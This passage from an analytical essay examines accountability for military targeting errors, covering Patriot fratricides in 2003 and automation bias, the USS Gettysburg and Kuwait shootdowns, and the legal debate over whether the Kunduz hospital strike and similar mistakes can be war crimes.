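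Those codes normally come over a data link from battalion headquarters, but this battery had no link because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air traffic. The rules of engagement still allowed a battery without a data link to fire in self-defence. The board considered the rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

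Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but not false alarms. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and thought the software might have reclassified the track if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier study for the Army, gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. The difference matters to any judgement of the crew, because an operator can question a classification in a minute but can do little more than accept or reject it in ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as time from the first warning and time from when firing became possible.

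### An order that meant "fire"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Patriot units kept the automatic mode on but set their launchers to standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system showed an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries under the director were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

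The interceptor's own radar seeker switches on near the end of the flight to find the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 flying in the area. The pilot died. In his earlier account, Hawley says that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is how people usually describe the case. In his later, more exact account, he says that the software misclassified a track that matched no real object. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

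### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft. McCarthy counts three fratricides in summarising the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The third is probably an incident on 24 March in which an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft.

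The Defense Science Board compared the same events with the total number of coalition sorties, which was about 41,000 in 30 days of operations, or more than 4,000 for every missile that the Patriots engaged. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, roughly one in 20,000, but real threats were so scarce that almost a fifth of all engagements were mistakes. An operator who had learned that the system was nearly always right would have been correct about radar tracks in general, but not about the few on which the system proposed to fire.

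### What the reviews found and whom they blamed

The RAF board and the US Army investigated the Tornado shootdown in parallel and shared information openly. US Central Command (CENTCOM) made the American result public in a news release, which American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported 14 months after the shootdown. An Army board of inquiry examined the fratricides more broadly, but its reports are classified except for the passages Hawley quotes.

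| Review | Main causes | Treatment of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board (Tornado) | Eight contributory factors, involving both the battery and the aircraft | No fault found with the Patriot crew |
| Central Command (Tornado) | Failure of the aircraft's transponder | No negligence; nobody charged or disciplined |
| Army board | Training by "rote drills"; crews with too little expertise for so lethal a system | Reprimand recommended for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case |
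| Defense Science Board | Known transponder faults; poor sharing of the air picture; too much automation | None in its public summary |
| Hawley's Army study | Design, testing and training decisions made years earlier | Warning against blaming operators |

The RAF board and Central Command agreed that the crew had done nothing wrong, but they described the causes differently. Central Command's release, as reported by American Forces Press Service, attributed the misidentification to a failure on board the victims' aircraft. The RAF board had only deduced that failure, and it listed seven other factors, most of them on the ground. The full American investigation may have gone further than the short news release, but the only cause Washington gave the public was a fault in the dead airmen's equipment, much as the 1994 accident board had blamed the helicopters' transponder codes.

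Central Command also found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That is a good defence for the crew, but not for whoever approved those rules, left worldwide classification criteria in place for a war against Iraq, or sent a battery into action without its radios. Neither inquiry seems to have named those people or their offices.

The Army board came closest to assigning fault. It recommended that the tactical director in the F/A-18 case receive a reprimand from a general, reasoning that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He does not say whether the Army issued it.

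Hawley had warned the Army about these hazards 11 years earlier, so he has a stake in finding the institution at fault. In the board's favour, a tactical director ought to know what mode the batteries are in. But the standby arrangement was less than two weeks old, and it had turned an ordinary preparatory order into a command to fire. The tactical director had only moments to recognise this, far less time than the people who devised the arrangement. Of the cases so far, this one comes nearest to a moral crumple zone, since the proposed punishment fell on the person closest to a launch that the machine had started.

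### Tracing the causes back

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. He worried about operators' lack of vigilance and what he called their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

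The team's causal model starts well before the war. Designers automated most of the engagement and left the operators whatever the machine could not do, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and neither the training courses nor the operating procedures covered it. After 1991 the culture of the branch stressed "trusting the system without question". Training rewarded crews for performing set routines smoothly, and the Army's posting practices put inexperienced people in key positions.

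The expected result is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Hawley describes two forms of it. Operators stop monitoring closely, and they follow the machine's recommendation when a decision comes. Even diligent operators can do both, because people are bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, which Vane summed up as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

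Some of the evidence behind this model dates from before the war. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq, and the test reports also predated the shootdowns. Judged by duty, means and prior warning, as in the Black Hawk case, the Patriot's developers and testers are stronger candidates for fault than the crews.

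Hawley's 2007 study partly identifies who was responsible. An Army manager had asked how 20 years of human-factors work on the Patriot could have missed these problems. Hawley's team reviewed the old assessments and found that many of the problems had begun to appear in test results, but evaluators had recorded them as training issues to be fixed later, and most never were. Testers had assumed, without checking, that operators would make up for the software's mistakes in classifying tracks. Hawley holds his own profession responsible, along with the main contractor, the Army's developers and its testing organisation. But he wrote the study to improve practice, and no convening authority had asked him whether any of these offices had failed in a duty.

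### What a STAMP analysis adds

McCarthy's work is a master's thesis supervised by Nancy Leveson, who also co-wrote the analysis of the Black Hawk shootdown discussed earlier. It applies Leveson's method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), which treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst first identifies the hazards and the constraints that would have prevented them, for example that missiles must not be launched at friendly aircraft. The analyst then maps the hierarchy of people and equipment that should have enforced each constraint, and asks at every level which instructions or feedback were missing and what the people there believed about the situation. Their beliefs matter because a sensible person who misunderstands the situation will take wrong actions.

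Applied to the Tornado, the method covers every level from the battery through battalion headquarters, the air wing, and the separate land and air commands to the joint headquarters in Qatar. The RAF board had already found much of what it identifies, but some of it is new. Battalion headquarters could have passed narrower classification criteria to the battery by radio, and the battery's crew could have typed them in, so the missing data link does not fully explain why the broad criteria stayed in use. The ground crew had checked only one of the Tornado's transponder modes before the flight. A ground check can also show little about whether the codes are right, since the technicians would presumably test the transponder against the same codes they had just loaded. Nobody reported the silent transponder at any control point during the mission.

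McCarthy worked from published summaries, so the analysis cannot establish some important points, such as whether headquarters considered the danger to friendly aircraft when it let the battery operate alone. The analysis also finds that every level of command violated some constraint, but this does not show that each could reasonably have done better. If the constraint is that friendly aircraft must be properly identified, shooting one down violates it by definition.

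McCarthy, like Leveson, set out to explain decisions without assigning blame. Yet STAMP requires a list of which office was responsible for which safeguard, and an inquiry would need the same list to find fault in the strict sense. STAMP does not include the further step of asking whether the office knew of the problem and had the means to fix it.

### Which lessons lasted

The quickest response to the shootdowns came after the F/A-18 loss, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They did not launch again during the invasion. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the rule in effect removed the Patriot from the war. By good luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

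Slower reforms followed. The Defense Science Board recommended more human control and training with confusing scenarios. The Army tried out a larger command post because it believed two people in a van could no longer run engagements safely. In 2005 and 2006 it prepared for and ran an operational test of new software meant to fix many of the faults exposed in Iraq. Hawley's team watched the test unit complete its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. The formal request to release the software to units mostly left these problems out.

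By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight to the firing decision, put incidents like those of 2003 into the training, and taught operators how to question a classification. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, the old errors came back. The reforms that lasted were mostly ones the Army could add to an existing course or procedure without changing how it manages soldiers' careers, as the stalled reforms would have required.

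Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of automated weapons. Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and that developers considered the requirement met if a person sat at the console. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The jet's crew ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Navy published its command investigation a year later, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended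 Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describe it in detail.

Many conditions resembled those of 2003. The Gettysburg's equipment for reading transponders had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had to restrict its radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The ship was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

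Once firing began, the means of stopping it failed as well. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had labelled a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

This time the investigators held the captain responsible and judged the decision to fire wrong given all the information available. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained it. The Navy had already relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. The fleet commander at the time, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. By the time the investigation came out, Wikoff was commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa.

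It is unclear how far the discipline went. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states only that the Navy had taken "appropriate accountability actions". A senior officer told reporters that these covered all the operators involved and that there was no obligation to publish them. The Navy blacked out names and punishments, and Hodges's name does not appear in the report at all. This secrecy protects individuals from public shaming, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing how the Navy treated a junior sailor and an admiral. It had already caused trouble inside the strike group. The aircrew's accounts reached social media, and investigators found that the crew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability and because nothing had been done to prevent another shootdown.

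The moral crumple zone also fits this case only partly. The captain lost a command over a decision made with bad data, and the transponder problem turned out to affect ships across the fleet. But the Navy admitted the defects, spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, and started 15 training initiatives, rather than protecting the technology's reputation. It did treat the equipment's makers more gently than its user, since the same senior officer praised the contractors for fixing the software quickly and did not discuss how the faults had got into service.

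The captain of the Vincennes kept his command after his ship killed 290 civilians, while the captain of the Gettysburg lost command within weeks of shooting down a jet, though nobody died. Outcome bias would predict the reverse. The Gettysburg investigators had evidence that equipment faults had been neglected for weeks, and the Navy may have become stricter in the 36 years between the incidents. It may also matter that the people fired on in 2024 were the Navy's own pilots, who could give evidence and complain.

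### Kuwait, 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggests a missile battery on the ground. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared the incident with the Patriot shootdowns.

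That comparison may rest on the wrong weapon. Within a day or so, people familiar with the incident told reporters they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an American official said one Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that an F/A-18 had shot down the jets. But the list of losses in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which runs to at least September, attributes the loss of the three jets to friendly fire and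 names no weapon.

The account that a fighter shot down the aircraft is better supported, though it still depends largely on unnamed officials. If it is right, the case resembles the Black Hawk shootdown more than the Patriot shootdowns, because a pilot had to identify the aircraft. The former pilot pointed out that an F-15E merely flying along shows no hostile intent. Neither government appears to have published an investigation. An American inquiry would have no power to discipline a Kuwaiti pilot, just as the RAF board had no power to discipline the Patriot crew in 2003.

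On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and a full investigation is under way (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Two days later the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, argued that there was nothing friendly about such incidents and that service members deserved accurate terms. *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) reports that officials had not explained how the mistake happened, identified the other aircraft, or disclosed whether it had fired.

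## The Kunduz hospital strike and the law of mistakes

Early on 3 October 2015, a US Air Force gunship fired on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to American officials. The gunship's crew watched the building for about an hour before firing, far longer than a Patriot crew has, and no machine chose the target or fired by itself. A command investigation found breaches of the law of armed conflict, and commanders disciplined 16 people, but nobody faced a criminal charge. US Central Command said this was because the attack had been unintentional. Lawyers have argued ever since over whether that was reason enough.

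### How the crew came to fire on a hospital

Taliban fighters had seized Kunduz on 28 September, and US Special Forces were helping Afghan troops retake it. On the night of 2 October, the Afghans planned to attack a prison the Taliban had taken over and asked for air support. *Centcom Report on the Kunduz Hospital Attack* (2016), by the law professor Peter Margulies, describes what followed. The gunship, an AC-130U, took off early because of a report that American troops were under attack, so nobody had time to load the no-strike list into its computers. Staff on the ground then emailed the list, but the aircraft's satellite data link had failed. Nobody checked whether the email had arrived, although the staff could have read out the hospital's coordinates by radio.

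The Afghans supplied a grid reference for the prison, and a Special Forces controller on the ground relayed it to the crew, but it led them to an open field. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that November that the aircraft had moved several miles off its normal orbit to avoid a suspected missile, and that its sensors were less accurate at that distance. The grid reference may therefore have been right.

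The crew then looked for a building that matched the Afghans' description and settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the prison. According to two Army lawyers, Meier and Hill, in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* (2018), the crew member operating the television sensor noticed that another building, which was the prison, also fitted. The crew asked several times which one the ground force meant, and the answers led them back to the hospital. For example, when they asked whether the target was a large T-shaped building, someone on the ground said yes. The ground force also mentioned an arch-shaped gate, which many buildings in the area had. The controller could not see the target, according to Military.com's *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016). The hospital carried MSF's own emblem but no red cross or red crescent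 that the crew could readily see at night.

The crew's headquarters at Bagram air base could still have caught the error. Campbell said that just before firing, the crew gave headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody there noticed the match.

The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF staff began telling American officials at about 2:19 that the hospital was under attack. Within a few minutes, American personnel asked the crew whether the MSF hospital was safe. The crew replied that they had not touched it and had hit only the T-shaped building and those beside it. They kept firing until about 2:38, when the Special Forces commander on the ground realised that the T-shaped building was the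 hospital. The investigators judged the response during those 19 minutes inadequate. They counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised the figure to 42, including 14 of its own staff (MSF, 2016).

As in the Black Hawk shootdown, several safeguards failed on the same night, although the people involved had time to use them.

### The findings and the discipline

Campbell, who commanded the forces under scrutiny, ordered the investigation but brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to run it, led by Major General William Hickman. Their team visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence. MSF asked instead for an investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that needs the consent of the governments involved. A month after the attack, MSF reported that neither the US nor the Afghan government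 had agreed. MSF's own review, based on sixty debriefings of its employees, found no armed combatants and no fighting in the hospital grounds.

Campbell approved Hickman's findings on 21 November 2015, and the military published a redacted version the following April as *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2016). Hickman's team attributed the attack to human error, made worse by equipment failures, poor procedures and fatigue. They concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

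Margulies reports that the investigators went well beyond finding error and concluded that the ground force commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement. The rules allowed air strikes only in response to a hostile act. The commander said he had seen an attack on a friendly convoy, but aircraft video, radio transcripts and tracking data contradicted his account, and he could not have seen the convoy from where he was. The strike would have broken the rules even if it had hit the correct building.

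Campbell concluded that some personnel had breached both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. That finding meets the strict definition of fault, although the military withheld their names. He dealt with 12 of the 16 people himself, including a general, with measures ranging from retraining to removal from command, according to CENTCOM (2016). He referred five people who had returned to the United States, one of whom he had already removed from command, to General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command. Votel issued four letters of reprimand or admonishment and ordered boards to review whether three aircrew members should keep their flight certification. The fifth person received a written reprimand from Army Special Operations Command.

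Such letters can end an officer's career, but no one was charged over Kunduz. The Air Force had charged six officers after the Black Hawk shootdown, which killed fewer people. The commanders who handled Kunduz chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and faulty equipment had contributed to them.

They also gave more than 9,000 personnel extra training on the rules of engagement by the end of November 2015. Crews now take off with the no-strike list already loaded, so a broken data link should matter less.

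### When a mistake is an offence

A military can break the law of armed conflict without any of its members committing a crime. The rule most relevant to Kunduz is the duty to take feasible precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under the Manual, attackers must show "due regard" for civilian casualties but need not do everything possible, and poor military judgement is not in itself a breach.

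A crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Lawyers distinguish four levels, and the argument over Kunduz is about which level is enough to make the strike a crime.

| State of mind | What it would mean for someone who attacks a hospital | Where it can be enough for guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Meant to hit a hospital | All the systems discussed here |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain that it was a hospital | International Criminal Court, for most war crimes |
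| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial, unjustified risk that it was a hospital, and attacked anyway | Rulings of the Yugoslavia tribunal; manslaughter under US military law |
| Negligence | Did not see the risk, but a reasonable person would have | Negligent homicide and dereliction of duty under US military law |

An honest mistake of fact rules out intent and knowledge, because someone who sincerely believes a hospital is a Taliban prison does not intend to attack a hospital. Such a mistake is a defence under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), even if the belief was foolish.

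The broader law of armed conflict is stricter. In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), the law professor Hathaway and the investigative journalist Khan draw on the international lawyer Marko Milanovic to separate reasonable mistakes from unreasonable ones. In 1999 a NATO pilot bombed a railway bridge in Serbia, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross it. That mistake was arguably reasonable, at least for the first of the two bombs. In the same campaign an American crew destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it relied on an outdated map. Milanovic considers that mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since many feasible checks would have caught it. An unreasonable mistake of this kind breaches the duty of precaution even when nobody is guilty of a crime. Hathaway and Khan put Kunduz in the same category.

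American military law reaches a similar result through different reasoning. Meier and Hill explain that killing in war is normally lawful because a soldier acts with public authority, but that this protection depends on complying with the law of war. A soldier who loses it can face ordinary charges such as murder or manslaughter. The case of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which pro-Russian separatists shot down over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, shows why the protection matters. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence, although the missile's crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The court held that the separatists had no combatant's right to shoot down any aircraft, so the mistake did not help the defendants.

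For soldiers who do have that right, the threshold for prosecution is high. Meier and Hill cite Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops destroyed villages, roads and ports across northern Norway in the mistaken belief that Soviet forces were pursuing them. A Nuremberg tribunal held that Rendulic "may have erred in the exercise of his judgement" but had committed no crime. Army guidance issued in 2017, partly in response to Kunduz, follows the same principle. Most targeting duties leave room for judgement, so an unintentional error is criminal only if it amounts to plain incompetence or an abuse of discretion and the person was culpably negligent in the circumstances as they appeared at the time. Meier and Hill expect prosecutions to be extremely rare.

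A person can lose the defence of ignorance, however. The tribunal that heard Rendulic's case also held that commanders cannot plead ignorance of reports they had a duty to read. Meier and Hill apply this reasoning to the no-strike list. Someone who had a duty to check the list before an attack, and neglected it badly enough, could not plead that they didn't know the building was a hospital. Hickman's team established that the hospital was on the list and that the crew did not have the list on board. According to Meier and Hill, the team never addressed whether anyone in the crew or the chain of command had a duty to check it by hand.

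That omission also matters for dereliction of duty, usually the easiest charge to prove. A prosecutor has to show that service members knew or should have known of a duty and failed to perform it, on purpose or through neglect, but does not have to show that they intended harm. If an investigation does not establish whose duty it was to consult the list, the prosecutor lacks the first element of the offence.

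Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so if a gunship crew makes an honest mistake that is not a crime, the officer who sent them up without a no-strike list is not liable under it. Hathaway and Khan point out that lawyers do not generally read the doctrine as a duty to design systems that keep civilian deaths low. The ground force commander at Kunduz was in a different position, because the investigators had found that the commander personally and wilfully broke the rules.

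### Whether a war crime requires intent

Central Command justified the absence of war crimes charges by saying that the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Votel, who had by then taken over Central Command, was more categorical at a press briefing, saying that the lack of intent "takes it out of the realm of a war crime" (The Washington Times, 2016).

Critics answered that this misstated the law. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the absence of charges "inexplicable", since there were precedents for prosecuting reckless acts. The criticism also came from lawyers who were sympathetic to the outcome. Margulies thought the decision not to prosecute was defensible but called its premise inaccurate. Meier and Hill also call it inaccurate, because in the American view even grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, the violations that states must prosecute, can result from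 culpable negligence. (Strictly, the grave-breach rules apply to wars between states, so they probably did not cover the fighting in Kunduz.)

The critics' international case rests on the word "wilfully", which Additional Protocol I uses to define which attacks on civilians are grave breaches. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long read it to include recklessness, and in 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal agreed in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court's statute does require intent and knowledge, but its drafters specified that it should not limit other international law. Hathaway and Khan argue that a stricter test makes sense for a court of last resort and leaves the wider standard in place for national courts.

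*Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021), by a former Army legal adviser, is the most detailed reply. Cox finds that recklessness is enough for a war crime only in specific, limited conditions. The ICRC's study of customary law supports its general rule with a single judgment, which concerned the abuse of prisoners in a camp. The Galić judges took their definition from an ICRC commentary, so the ICRC and the tribunal are less independent of each other than they appear. Cox also argues that tribunals' opinions are only secondary evidence of customary law, which states make through their practice.

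Cox has a point about the sources. Hathaway and Khan cite a longer list of rulings, but several concern prisoners, or people who ordered or assisted crimes, and none involves attackers who aimed at a military target and picked the wrong building. International law on reckless targeting is less settled than the critics suggest. This uncertainty barely helps Central Command's case, because its commanders were applying American military law, which clearly has offences that require no intent. Manslaughter requires culpable negligence, which Margulies equates with recklessness, and negligent homicide requires only simple negligence.

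Margulies thinks a better explanation would have been that no single person knew enough. The crew could see the building but did not have the no-strike list. Headquarters at Bagram had both the list and the building's coordinates, which weakens this explanation somewhat, but nobody there noticed the match. It would also have been hard to prove that any one person's error was a substantial cause of the deaths, because so many errors contributed to them. Meier and Hill likewise doubt that a prosecution would have succeeded.

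The evidence on awareness is mixed. The crew doubted for an hour that they had the right building, but that does not mean they suspected it was a hospital. The call during the attack is more troubling, because from then on the crew knew that people were worried about an MSF hospital nearby, yet they kept firing for about a quarter of an hour at a building they had never positively identified. They may well have been sure that the hospital was somewhere else. A court-martial could have tested how sure they were and whether they had good reason to be.

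Margulies also thinks Central Command overlooked an obvious charge, that the ground force commander had made false statements to investigators about the convoy. He suspects the charge was not worth pursuing, since a conviction would have brought minor punishment and the reprimand was enough to end the commander's career. He may be right, but a trial would have produced far more of a public record than a reprimand with the name blacked out.

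### Hathaway and Khan on repeated mistakes

Hathaway and Khan argue that officials use the word "mistake" to end questions about responsibility, although some mistakes are crimes. If recklessness is enough for a war crime, a person who consciously disregards an unjustified risk to civilians may be guilty even without wanting any civilian to die. They count the shooting down of Flight 17 as an example and Kunduz only as "perhaps" one.

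Their second category, the systemic mistake, draws on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon. In a systemic mistake, the same kinds of error recur because nobody fixes the process behind them, even if no single strike is reckless. Hathaway, who wrote this part of the article without Khan, argues that the recklessness then lies in the failure to correct a known fault.

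The legal basis is Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. A state must investigate and prosecute serious violations by its forces, and it owes full reparation for breaches even if no court convicts anyone. By that standard, Campbell's finding that US personnel had broken the law of armed conflict seems to make the United States responsible for Kunduz. The US government offered what it called condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Governments often make such payments without admitting legal liability.

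Hathaway goes further and reads "ensure respect" as a duty to find and fix the causes of repeated errors. This is more a proposal than settled law. The article acknowledges that current rules apply to each strike separately, and that the United States has resisted even the ICRC's less ambitious reading of the phrase.

The law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. At present, militaries make each estimate afresh, however wrong their previous ones were. One proposed reform, from Hathaway, is for states to compare predicted with actual results and adjust later estimates accordingly. If, for example, a force predicted ten civilian deaths over six months and killed 40, it would have to multiply its next predictions by four. A force that had overestimated the harm would have more freedom to attack. Hathaway admits that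 reliable figures on actual deaths would be hard to get, and that lawyers do not usually treat proportionality as arithmetic.

The same approach could extend to software. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that AI may make it harder to blame individuals but creates no special problem for holding states responsible. On this view, the real difficulty predates AI, because the law has never been clear about what follows from a mistake. A UN mission has found grounds to believe that the Minab school strike was a war crime, so the standard for mistakes may have practical consequences there too.

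### The case against criminalising more mistakes

The law professor Jens David Ohlin, in *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016), accepts that the killings were reckless or negligent but objects to stretching "intent" to cover them. Commanders often approve lawful strikes while knowing that some civilians will probably die. If recklessness counted as intent, Ohlin argues, every such strike would become an intentional attack on civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a separate matter. They have a reasonable case, since recklessness means taking an unjustified risk and a proportionate strike is supposed to be justified. But Ohlin's solution, a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians, is cleaner because courts would not have to call reckless acts intentional.

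A more common worry is that courts would punish reasonable decisions made in combat. Cox warns that a general recklessness standard could turn many accidents into war crimes, which any capable state might then prosecute. Recklessness legally requires awareness of an unjustified risk, so it should not cover a soldier who made a reasonable judgement. But judges and juries could misapply the standard because of the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski measured. After seeing photographs of a burnt hospital, they may conclude too easily that the crew must have known the risk.

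Fear of prosecution could also make soldiers hesitate when their comrades need help, or say less to investigators afterwards. Hathaway and Khan answer that protecting civilians and winning wars go together. They cite research from Iraq, where civilians saw armed forces as less legitimate when those forces took less care. That research concerns the effects of killing civilians and does not measure how a gunship crew would act if they feared a trial. Hathaway concedes that expanding individual criminal liability is probably not the best way to reduce errors caused by faulty systems, and would start with duties that leave less room for battlefield judgement, such as keeping strike logs and preserving video. Commanders could discipline people for neglecting those duties without second-guessing anyone's decision to fire.

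## The Kabul drone strike and the US civilian casualty files

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and was arriving home. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and American officers expected another at any moment. They still had more time than the gunship crew at Kunduz, because they watched Ahmadi's car for eight hours before firing.

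General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, explained the decision at a press briefing, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). US intelligence analysts thought Islamic State planners were using a particular compound and would probably attack with a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. The analysts began following Ahmadi's car that morning when it stopped at a building they took for a safe house. The building was the home of Ahmadi's boss, and Ahmadi had come to pick up a laptop.

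From then on, the analysts interpreted ordinary behaviour as preparation for an attack. They decided that a package held explosives because someone had handled it carefully, and that Ahmadi took an indirect route to avoid surveillance. The containers he later loaded into the car held water for the family. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that a Central Command strike cell in Qatar made these assumptions.

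Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar error within minutes, during a battle. In Kabul the long watch may have made the error worse, because each thing the analysts found suspicious made the next look more so. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later told reporters that the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to miss at the time.

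Analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and within about three hours officials assessed that at least three children were dead. The Pentagon still defended the strike publicly, and Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after a New York Times investigation showed who Ahmadi was.

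### Said's review and the decision not to punish

The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a new investigation, and Said, who was outside Central Command, completed it in 45 days. He interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part in the strike, and reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier reviews. The full report is classified, but the public conclusions are in a short summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

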